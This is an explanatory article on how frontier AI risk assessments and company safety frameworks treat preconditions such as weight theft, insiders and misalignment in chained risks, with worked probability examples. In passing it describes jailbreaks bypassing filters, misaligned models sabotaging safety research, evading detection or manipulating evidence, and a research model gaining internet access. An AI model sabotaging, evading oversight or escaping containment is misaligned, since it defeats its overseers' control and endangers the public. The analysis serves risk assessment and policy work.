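# Preconditions and chained risks in frontier AI risk assessments

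## What it means for a risk to depend on a precondition

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier AI risk assessment estimates how likely such a model is to contribute to serious harm, and how bad that harm would be. The models' developers write most of these assessments. Most of the harms they consider would require several steps in sequence. A precondition is an event that must occur, or a state that must hold, before a later step can happen. A chained risk is one that comes about only if all the steps occur. Assessors often give a chained risk a low rating because one of its preconditions looks improbable, which is sometimes correct but sometimes understates the risk.

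Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives a typical example. It considers how an individual or small group might get sustained help from one of Anthropic's Claude models in making a known chemical or biological weapon. In one scenario, the group steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can then run it without the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop it from giving harmful help. The report says theft would be "very challenging for the majority of attackers" and rates the risk for this whole category of weapon as "very low but not negligible".

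The scenario requires stolen weights, and the difficulty of stealing them helps keep the rating down. The scenario cannot be more probable than the theft, but this requirement does not establish how probable the theft is. Even without a theft, the same group might cause the same harm by getting the same help another way. The February report describes five ways that involve no stolen weights, including a jailbreak (a prompting method that gets past the safeguards) and the abuse of an account that Anthropic has exempted from its filters.

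A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm with an AI model, and by what steps. Each sequence of steps is a route, and one harm may have several. Besides stolen weights, two preconditions come up often. Some routes need an insider, a person with authorised access to the developer's systems, such as an employee or contractor. Others need a misaligned model, one that acts on aims its developers did not intend and would object to. For example, such a model might tamper with safety research while working inside the company that built it.

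### The chain rule

For a route with three steps, A, B and C, probability theory gives the chance that all three occur:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose a harm that would kill a million people could result from three events in a single year (the figures are invented). There is a 5% chance that a criminal group steals a model's weights. If it does, there is a 10% chance that someone uses the copy in a serious attempt to build a weapon, and that attempt has a 4% chance of succeeding. The probability of the whole route is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

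The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any three events, including events that influence one another. The conditional probabilities account for that influence. The 10% therefore has to be the chance of a serious attempt given that a theft has already happened, and a figure for criminal groups in general would be wrong.

Some published assessments contain chains of this kind. In February, Anthropic named three steps for novel chemical and biological weapons far more damaging than any seen so far: a well-resourced attempt to design such a weapon, success in developing it, and its deliberate or accidental release. It called each step plausible and the whole sequence "highly unlikely", but gave no figures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August did give figures, which the blogger thezvi (2026) relays in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It puts the chance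 that each threat actor makes an attempt at 1–10%, the chance that each attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that a successful weapon is used at 5–20% per decade.

Multiplying the three ranges gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one actor. The totals that thezvi quotes run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are ten times the single-actor figures, which would be consistent with about ten such actors. The spread matters as much as the level. Each of the three ranges spans at most a factor of ten, but the top of the resulting range is 400 times the bottom.

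### Conditional, unconditional and marginal risk

In the invented example, if the theft has happened, the chance of the attack is 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004, or 1 in 250. This is the conditional risk, which assumes that a stated precondition holds. The unconditional risk, which includes the chance of every precondition, is 1 in 5,000. It is twenty times smaller because the chance of theft is one in twenty.

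Neither figure measures how bad the attack would be. The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives that standard priority for frontier AI. Multiplying probability by severity gives expected harm. If the attack would kill a million people, the unconditional expected harm of the stolen-weights route is 200 deaths a year and the conditional expected harm is 4,000. Where several harms are possible, the assessor adds up the products.

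An improbable chain can still deserve a high priority if its expected harm is large. The February report cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that Covid-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output. A 1% yearly chance of an equal loss is an expected loss of $138 billion a year, not counting deaths. Anthropic uses expected damages to decide which threats to prioritise, though it says it sometimes makes rough estimates and at other times reasons informally.

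Marginal risk is the risk that a developer's model adds to what would exist without it. Suppose the people who made the attempt with stolen weights would have tried anyway with other tools, and would have succeeded 1% of the time instead of 4%. Then only three of the four percentage points are marginal, and the route's marginal expected harm is 150 deaths a year out of 200. This subtraction is separate from the discount for theft. An assessor may apply either, both or neither, and readers can't tell which from a rating of "low" alone.

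Anthropic measures marginal risk against the risks that other developers' systems already pose. If every developer reported only marginal risk, each could truthfully report a small one while the industry's total was large. Anthropic therefore also gives an "absolute" rating, for a world in which all developers had models and practices like its own. In the February section on known weapons, it uses the same words for both ratings.

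For misaligned models the August report builds severity into the chain. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out the construction. Risk there means the expected harm that mitigations fail to prevent. Anthropic divides it into harm through eight listed pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose. For each type of misalignment that might act through the listed pathways, it multiplies three factors:

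risk = P(the misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated

Judging such a rating requires knowing which quantity each claim describes. The report's claim that one type of misalignment is "very unlikely" concerns the first factor, and its claims that harm is "likely to be mitigated" concern the third. Some of the other claims use "low" to describe expected harm. According to the post, the report states no level for one factor, the harm to expect if a misalignment that Anthropic does not know about turned out to affect the model's behaviour broadly.

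### Counting, assuming or excluding a precondition

An assessor can count a precondition by multiplying the risk by the precondition's probability, assume it by stating the result as if the precondition held, or exclude it by leaving out the routes that depend on it. The February report uses all three approaches.

Anthropic's assessment mostly combines preconditions in words rather than numbers. In one scenario, an attacker buys a jailbreak on the black market. For this to work, the sellers would have to deal only with buyers who keep the jailbreak from Anthropic, and the attacker would have to be one of those buyers. The purchase would also expose the attacker to detection. Anthropic applies the chain rule of probability informally here, judging "the conjunction of these events" unlikely without assigning a probability to each.

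Anthropic tests what its models can do by assuming that some preconditions for misuse are already met. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for a control group with only the internet. This result is conditional on the safeguards being absent, and does not measure how often a malicious user would get access to the model without them. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its weaker models, which it says contribute little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to threat actors. A low risk rating that assumes full access is more robust than one that relies on security, because it still holds if the model is stolen.

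Anthropic's protections against theft of its stronger models' weights do not aim to stop state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders". A footnote defines sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. An employee with no special skill could therefore count as one.

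The choice of treatment can change a headline rating even when the underlying facts stay the same. The invented example could include a second route that needs no theft, in which a user jailbreaks the public product and causes the same attack. This route would have a probability of 1 in 50,000 a year from start to finish. The rating scale would use "very low" for anything below 1 in 10,000 a year, "low" from there up to 1 in 1,000, and "moderate" above that. The chance of both routes succeeding in one year is negligible, so their probabilities can be added.

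| Treatment of the theft | Sum of the two routes | Chance in a year | Expected deaths | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | 0.0002 + 0.00002 | about 1 in 4,500 | 220 | Low |
| Assumed | 0.004 + 0.00002 | about 1 in 250 | 4,020 | Moderate |
| Excluded | 0.00002 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | Very low |

The highest figure is about 200 times the lowest. All three are correct as long as each keeps its label, such as "moderate if the weights are stolen" or "very low, leaving theft aside". If a summary drops the label, readers may take the figure for the unconditional risk and so overestimate or underestimate that risk. For example, quoting the 1 in 250 as the yearly risk overstates it nearly twentyfold.

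The right treatment depends on the decision. The counted figure is right for an overall view of the danger. A developer deciding how much to spend on security needs the assumed figure, because the counted figure already includes the effect of the security being valued. In the example, lowering the chance of theft by one percentage point prevents 40 expected deaths a year. Exclusion is reasonable when another assessment covers the missing routes, or when the reader can see that they are missing.

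### Where an understatement can come from

Multiplying by a correct conditional probability is never an error. If theft has a 5% chance, the risk through theft is a twentieth of the risk given theft, and an assessor who left out that factor would overstate the risk. So the complaint that a developer "discounted for preconditions" doesn't show that its rating is too low. If a low rating on a chained risk is too low, the assessor has used a wrong number, ignored a dependence between steps, missed a route to the harm, or left an exclusion unstated.

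The August weapons chain shows how much a single estimate can affect the result. thezvi objects to the 1–10% chance of an attempt, partly because Anthropic itself believes that some weapons programmes already exist, and the February report does say that there is credible evidence of secret ones. Anthropic could reply that its figure is for attempts at something unprecedented, which existing programmes may not be pursuing. thezvi also finds 5–20% per decade much too low for the use of a finished weapon, given the history of accidental releases. Raising either estimate fivefold would raise the product fivefold, and the chain rule provides no way to determine who is right.

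Dependence is harder to see because each number may look sensible by itself. The August misalignment argument depends heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. As thezvi notes, the report concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

Between the two reports, a route came to light that none of Anthropic's published February scenarios describes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes traffic from outside contractors that Anthropic's biological filters never checked. By thezvi's account, it involved roughly 50,000 people over almost a year, and the filters did not run because the traffic was labeled "internal use". Nobody had to steal weights or find a jailbreak. In a footnote, Anthropic did consider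 periods when the filters are down, but it expected them to be rare, so part of the mistake was underestimating how often that would happen. In August Anthropic changed its February rating from "very low" to "low".

In a silent exclusion, the assessor knows about a route and leaves it out, and the reader of the rating cannot tell. Anthropic states its exclusions in the February report's section on weight security and again in the appendices. But the table in the executive summary lists "controls to prevent theft of model weights" among the mitigations, next to the rating, without mentioning the attackers those controls are not meant to stop. The text behind the rating refers to "the majority of attackers", who may well be unable to steal the weights. The probability of theft depends on the few who can, and it is unclear from the rating whether Anthropic counted them at some small probability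 or left them out.

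## How company frameworks and the EU code treat preconditions

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks from its models. It lists the harms the company assesses, the model abilities that call for extra protection, and the conditions for accepting the remaining risk. People assessing a particular model follow these rules, so the framework may already determine how they treat a precondition.

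Preconditions can appear in four parts of a framework. A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model could do or help a person do. One set of standards covers the safeguards on the model, and another covers the security of its weights. An acceptance rule states how the company decides whether the remaining risk is low enough. In each part, the words that set a precondition usually name an actor ("novice", "small teams"), a condition ("if", "with access to") or a stage ("before external deployment").

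Some documents label their exclusions. For example, Anthropic's August Risk Report has a section headed "Considerations outside the scope of this section". One of the eight claims in its argument about misaligned models is "Threat modeling is sufficient", which implies that no important route is missing.

Most frameworks have at least two of the four parts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a 2025 survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies and measures to secure model weights in eleven.

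### Versions in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version listed on the company's policy page as of its 2 December update (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, documents how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after its Astra model neared the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, two weeks after news of the rewrite, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached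 that threshold, so the company was still using the old framework.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached its third version in September 2025. Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework is in its second version. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice dates from July 2025, and its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta declined.

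### What a capability threshold assumes

Anthropic's first threshold covers models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's "High" threshold in the same field covers models that give "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known threats. Both thresholds assume that these people have the intent and full use of the model, so neither depends on how many of them want a weapon or whether they could get past the model's refusals.

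A threshold of this kind therefore concerns a conditional risk. In the invented example of stolen weights, an attempt had a 4% chance of success with the model and a 1% chance without it. If a threshold is defined by that difference, whether the model crosses it doesn't depend on whether the chance of theft is 5% or 0.05%. The assessor therefore can't cite good security or the rarity of would-be attackers as a reason why the model has not crossed it. Setting thresholds this way is practical because a company can test what a model can do before release, whereas the number of attackers and the quality of their jailbreaks may change afterwards.

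The Astra decision shows that a conditional finding can have consequences. OpenAI explains the Critical designation as meaning that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This would remain true even if no attacker ever had those tools and that access, but OpenAI still says that a model at this level requires stronger safeguards. The 2025 framework goes further and requires the company to halt development at Critical until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

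Thresholds can also assume misalignment. Anthropic has one such threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A system crosses it if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe, "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". The assessor doesn't have to show that the system has such a goal. The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's governance framework work similarly. A model reaches the second of the three tiers partly by being able to reliably evade detection, whether or not it is inclined to.

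Google DeepMind's framework traces the paths by which a model could cause severe harm and sets each "critical capability level" at the minimum capability a model would need to play a role, assuming no mitigations. Meta's thresholds depend on how much a model contributes to a threat scenario. In Meta's earlier Frontier AI Framework, from 2025, a model was "high" risk if it helped significantly with a scenario but did not enable anyone to carry it out. It was "critical" if it uniquely enabled the scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. That wording leaves more room to discount a model's risk than the other thresholds do. A model could stay at "high" if it did not help with one remaining hard step, or if another tool could also have enabled the scenario, because its contribution would then not be unique.

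A company that sets a threshold assuming access and intent must still specify the actor. For novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of Covid-19, Anthropic considers a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. A model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that helped only a much larger programme, which already employed such specialists, might not cross it.

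A yes-or-no threshold also has a weakness, because it works only if the company judges the model's ability correctly. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. Both practices reduce the chance that a dangerous model is missed because it scores just below a threshold.

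### Preconditions that act before any threshold

A harm that has no threshold escapes this treatment altogether. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets thresholds only for "Tracked Categories" of capability, currently biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A category qualifies if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables.
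- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for the harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

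The first criterion admits chained risks easily, because it requires a pathway to exist but not to be likely. The second can exclude a risk for reasons unrelated to its size. OpenAI keeps several abilities, including acting for long periods without human direction (long-range autonomy) and undermining safeguards, on a separate research list because they don't meet the criteria. Some of these call for a response only when another condition holds. For long-range autonomy, for example, the framework suggests requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category.

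OpenAI's two frameworks set different severity bars, so a claim that a risk falls outside "OpenAI's framework" needs to specify which one. The governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of losses, in a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would be covered by the governance framework but fall below the Preparedness Framework's bar.

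OpenAI's treatment of nuclear and radiological weapons shows a precondition acting at this early stage. OpenAI cites "significant physical barriers to success, like access to fissile material", as well as the classified expertise that a working weapon requires. Its upper tiers for weapons assistance describe only biological and chemical threats, though it says it will continue researching nuclear and radiological ones. Giving less weight to nuclear bombs looks reasonable, because a language model does little to help anyone produce enriched uranium. But the argument about fissile material doesn't apply to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material and don't need it to be fissile. An assessor who relies on a barrier should check that it applies to every weapon in the category.

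### How the discount returns

When a model crosses a threshold, the company usually has to decide whether its protections are good enough, which means considering access again. OpenAI evaluates how likely severe harm is in deployment, "using threat models that take our safeguards into account". Under its governance framework, it also judges the remaining risk by the scale and probability of harm and by the sufficiency of the safeguards. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of its levels for misuse.

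Counting the safeguards is correct, because they reduce the risk. But the company can understate the risk if it tests them against a narrower set of people than those who might attack. Suppose 100 groups try to misuse a model (again, the figures are invented). Ninety-five are unskilled, and the safeguards stop 99% of them. The other five are highly skilled, and the safeguards stop only 20% of them. On average, about one unskilled group and four skilled ones get through. A company that tested only unskilled attackers would correctly report that its safeguards stop 99% of them, but it would miss about four-fifths of the groups that succeed.

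Anthropic has acknowledged a limit of this sort in its own testing, saying that future misuse might come from actors more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate. One of its goals for 2026, recorded in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was therefore a method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report them. Anthropic reported in October that it had met the goal with an automated system. This is a higher standard of testing than before, but still some way short of what a state team with a large budget could do.

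Anthropic guards against another version of the problem by treating access through the product and access through theft together. For known weapons, it asks a developer to argue convincingly that its models do not much raise the chance of a catastrophe caused by individuals or small groups, whether "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Product surfaces are the apps and programming interfaces through which customers reach a model. A developer with excellent filters and weak security would fail this test, and so would one with the opposite combination. The set of actors that the argument must cover grows with the danger of the model:

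| Threshold | Actors the argument should cover | What Anthropic itself plans |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individual users and relatively small teams | Keep protections at least as strong as today's; it expects to meet the standard but gives no guarantee |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Threat actors in general, including well-resourced and well-staffed ones | Apply protections at least as strong as today's to a wider set of uses |
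| Automated research and development | Any user or team, including those backed by top-tier states, and malicious insiders with the highest access | Ambitious security research, central logs of AI development, and outside review of its Risk Reports; no guarantee |

The middle column lists what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. For novel weapons, the recommendation would probably mean security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels, while Anthropic plans to extend protections of the present standard. Anthropic does promise to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it believes it meets the matching standard. It also promises that, if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will require the full argument and delay development if necessary.

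Qualifiers narrow the scope further. In the row for known weapons, the suggested security measures are precautions against "opportunistic" theft, which does not include a planned theft by a capable group. In the other two rows, Anthropic would base security on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible governance regime. If such a regime were created, Anthropic would no longer count its members among those attackers, and the adequacy of the security would then depend on the members following the rules.

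The threshold for sabotage by a misaligned model assumes that the model has a harmful goal. At the next stage, the argument for safety may address this precondition with evidence that the model lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage. This is legitimate as long as the evidence is sound. Anthropic adds that once AI can automate research, assessors should carefully consider the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of that evidence.

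### Internal use as a boundary

Many protections take effect only when a company releases a model. OpenAI requires safeguards against biological misuse "before external deployment", although security controls apply earlier. Its governance framework covers external deployment and, "in some cases", internal deployment for risks that come from a model circumventing oversight. As worded, the framework's risk assessment would not cover an employee who used an internal model to plan an attack, although OpenAI may address that case elsewhere.

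A framework that sets weaker rules for internal use relies on two preconditions: only trusted people have internal access, and the company labels its traffic correctly. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic was labeled "internal use", which shows why the boundary between internal and external use needs checking.

OpenAI has since paid more attention to what happens before release, and its newer safeguards do not treat public release as a precondition for harm. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out protections for three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and measures against both misuse and misalignment after release. In September, the company had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days because a research model had gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without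 live internet access, and a model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published while that pause was in force, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and says that a framework to codify the practice is in preparation. For now, OpenAI's treatment of preconditions during training is spread across several documents.

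### Marginal and industry-wide risk

The frameworks also compare models with different baselines. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date matters because if each new model were compared only with models already on the market, a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any one step looking significant.

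Under its current policy, Anthropic can use marginal arguments when it decides whether to go ahead. It must still analyse the "absolute" risk for each threat model and acknowledge a significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies its decision partly by the marginal risk, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the Risk Report.

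The policy defines "absolute" risk as the risk that remains after Anthropic's mitigations, so an absolute rating already reflects the effect of safeguards and security. It excludes only the comparison with other developers.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has a provision on marginal risk. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that doing so does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and that it remains more protective than the competitor. Under both companies' policies, other developers' behaviour can therefore change what counts as acceptable, even if the model and its attackers stay the same.

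### What the EU Code requires

The Code requires more explicit reasoning about chains than the company frameworks do. Signatories must develop scenarios describing how each systemic risk they identify could come about. They must then use those scenarios to model the risk and set out the pathways to harm, and finally estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The probability estimate has to account for the preconditions in some way, though it can be a word such as "moderate" instead of a number.

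The Code also asks for risk tiers defined at least partly by what the model can do, so it assumes the precondition in the tier but includes its probability in the risk estimate. OpenAI follows this pattern. Its tiers describe abilities and do not include the probability of an attack, but it says it estimates severity and probability for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. It says its approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage.

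The Code requires each signatory to set a "security goal" for theft that names the threat actors its measures should stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other actors the signatory expects. A signatory therefore cannot easily leave out theft or insiders without saying so. But the Code does not specify how skilled an insider the measures must stop, so two signatories could both report that they cover insider threats while planning for insiders with very different levels of skill.

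Perhaps the most useful rule for chained risks requires developers to justify going ahead by explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. OpenAI has adopted the rule almost word for word, promising to document "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". If a low rating depends on the weights staying secure, the developer should list theft as one of those conditions. Signatories send the full reasoning to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

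### The case for stated exclusions

Developers have a serious argument for limiting their scope. No company can stop every attacker, so a promise to do so would be false unless the company stopped work. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It gives this as its reason for separating its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research institute, agrees that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow in practice, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

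A stated scope is also easier to audit than an untestable claim to be "secure". An outside reviewer can test whether a company's controls would stop a criminal group of a given skill. Anthropic has agreed to a yearly outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but the check does not cover "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that the company kept to its scope without assessing whether the scope was right. Outside reviewers of the Risk Reports do examine the reasoning, but a full review is required only in certain cases, such as when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information that readers need.

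The quality of the argument depends on the reasons for each exclusion, and Anthropic gives some. In May 2025 it excluded more insiders from the threats covered by the security standard that still applies to its models. It reasoned that the weapons threat it had in mind involved many people having access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It concluded that the few employees who could steal the weights made no significant difference to the risk. It said the main threat from the automation of AI research was sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which doesn't require theft.

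The first reason is sound while jailbreaks are an easier route than theft, but it weakens as safeguards improve. If jailbreaks account for nine-tenths of the risk and theft for one-tenth, reducing the jailbreak risk tenfold leaves theft with just over half of the remaining risk. The reasoning also leaves out the possibility that a thief publishes the weights, which would give many people an unguarded model at once. Both reasons apply to particular threats, and neither supports the same exclusion when a company assesses a model for novel weapons or for attacks on computer systems. An exclusion therefore needs a new justification whenever the model's abilities, the safeguards or the threat in question change.

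### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Assumed | Counted | Excluded or outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Access and intent at the weapons thresholds; a harmful goal at the sabotage threshold | Safeguards, security and evidence about the model's propensities | Larger and state-backed groups in the argument on known weapons; sophisticated insiders in the current security standard |
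| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Access and intent at the misuse thresholds; any plausible pathway is enough | Safeguards, when judging how likely severe harm is in deployment | Thresholds for any risk that fails one of the five criteria |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Access and intent in the misuse tiers; an inclination to evade control in the loss-of-control tiers | Probability and scale of harm after safeguards; physical barriers to nuclear weapons | Internal use, except in some cases where a model circumvents oversight |
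| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Access, intent and the absence of mitigations | Mitigations, in the safety case before release | Attackers beyond the recommended security level |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Somebody attempting a threat scenario | How far the model contributes to the scenario | Scenarios that Meta has not identified |
| EU Code of Practice | Access and intent where tiers describe abilities alone | Probability and severity of each systemic risk | Attackers outside the developer's stated security goal |

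## Writing a scenario as a chain of conditional probabilities

The EU Code lets developers estimate the probability of a harm in words. An assessor who wants numbers has to decide which events form the chain, find evidence for each, and combine the estimates while keeping track of their uncertainty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step procedure for this. A team at the non-profit SaferAI designed it for the systemic risks that the Code names, including biological weapons and loss of control, but has so far tested it in depth only on cyber attacks.

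### The six steps

In an example ransomware attack on a small business, a criminal group breaks in through a flaw in a public-facing program, copies the company's files, encrypts the originals and demands payment.

1. Define the scenarios. Each combines an actor, a target and a method of attack. Standard lists for cyber attacks give 560 combinations, so the team keeps a small set, favouring those that are plausible, common in the past or likely to benefit from AI. This leans towards familiar attacks. The team defends the choice for a forecast of the next twelve months, when it expects entirely new kinds of attack to be a small part of the risk.

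2. Break each scenario into parameters. There are four kinds: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each step succeeds, and the harm from a successful attack. Counting actors and attempts separately matters because AI could attract new criminals or let existing ones work faster.

3. Estimate a baseline without AI. The team uses incident records, case studies and expert review. To test the review, it gave one expert twelve probabilities after falsifying three of them, and the expert objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, although the expert knew that some values might be false.

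4. Choose indicators of what a model can do. These are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A good indicator is relevant to the step, has the confidence of other researchers, and is hard enough that the best models still fail much of it.

5. Map the indicators to the parameters. Experts consider a model that can reliably solve a given benchmark task and nothing harder, and estimate how likely the criminals would be to complete a given step with its help. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, giving a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess each time. After discussing their answers as a group, they estimate again.

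6. Combine the results. A computer draws one value for every parameter from the experts' ranges, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times. The output is a spread of possible results, which can support a statement such as "a 90% chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion".

Comparing the results with and without AI gives the marginal risk, except for loss-of-control scenarios, which have no baseline without AI. The procedure also probably understates the total harm when a few rare, extreme events cause most of it, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those events separately, which an assessor of catastrophic risks would nearly always need to do.

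### Results for cyber attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the six steps to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Nine of the 43 human experts the team approached estimated the effect of AI in the small-business ransomware scenario. That scenario has ten parameters, each estimated at five levels of difficulty, which meant about 50 sets of estimates per expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to give estimates as five different security specialists. One human expert then checked the model's figures for implausible values.

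In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was above the baseline when attackers had the best AI of October 2025. It was higher still with a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks the team used. Amateur phishing had the largest increase with the 2025 AI. The increases came mainly from additional attackers in some scenarios, and from a higher chance of success or greater damage in others.

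These figures are already dated. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the leading models solved about 93% of Cybench, one of the two benchmarks, by July 2026. They rejected Cybench as an indicator for that reason.

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI of 2025. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. It lowered several parameters slightly, and the small decreases multiplied into a large one. It also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average even when the best guess rises. The team's formula for the average of an unbounded quantity shows why:

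average = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage from an attack has a best guess of $0.5 million and a range of $0.1 million to $10 million (the figures are invented). The average is about $2 million. If an estimator says AI raises the best guess to $0.6 million, with a range of $0.3 million to $0.9 million, the average becomes $0.6 million. The expected damage falls by 70%, even though the estimator thought AI made the typical attack worse.

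The team compared the language model with the human experts on the one scenario that both had estimated. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. The humans estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times the model's figure. The model also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which makes little sense when that AI can do everything the less capable one can.

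Murray and colleagues therefore warn that the total risk results may be systematically too low. They advise against basing decisions directly on the figures without more validation, because using language models as estimators "is still experimental". They think the results can still help rank risks, but even a ranking needs care if the width of a range can turn an increase into a decrease.

### Attempts, success and harm

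Anterola and colleagues use a shorter formula with the same structure:

risk = attempts per year × probability of completing every stage × harm per success

The middle term applies the chain rule again, with one conditional probability for each stage. The weapons chain in Anthropic's August report has a similar form, but it gives a single range for the probability of success instead of dividing the attempt into stages.

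One line of their cyber calculation assumes that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 5,000 extra attempts a year at ransomware and similar attacks on large companies. If 60% succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The authors chose these inputs to illustrate the method and say nobody should use them to decide on a release without independent validation.

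To use the formula, an assessor has to decide what counts as an attempt, which determines where each precondition belongs. If "attempts" means every serious effort to cause the harm, then access to a capable model is a later stage with its own probability. If it means only efforts by people who already have access, the number of attempts already reflects that precondition, and multiplying by the chance of access would discount the risk twice. A similar problem arises in the cyber study with reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target. Because an attack that fails at this stage never starts, in some scenarios the team sets the stage's probability of success to 100% and accounts for failures by lowering the number of attempts.

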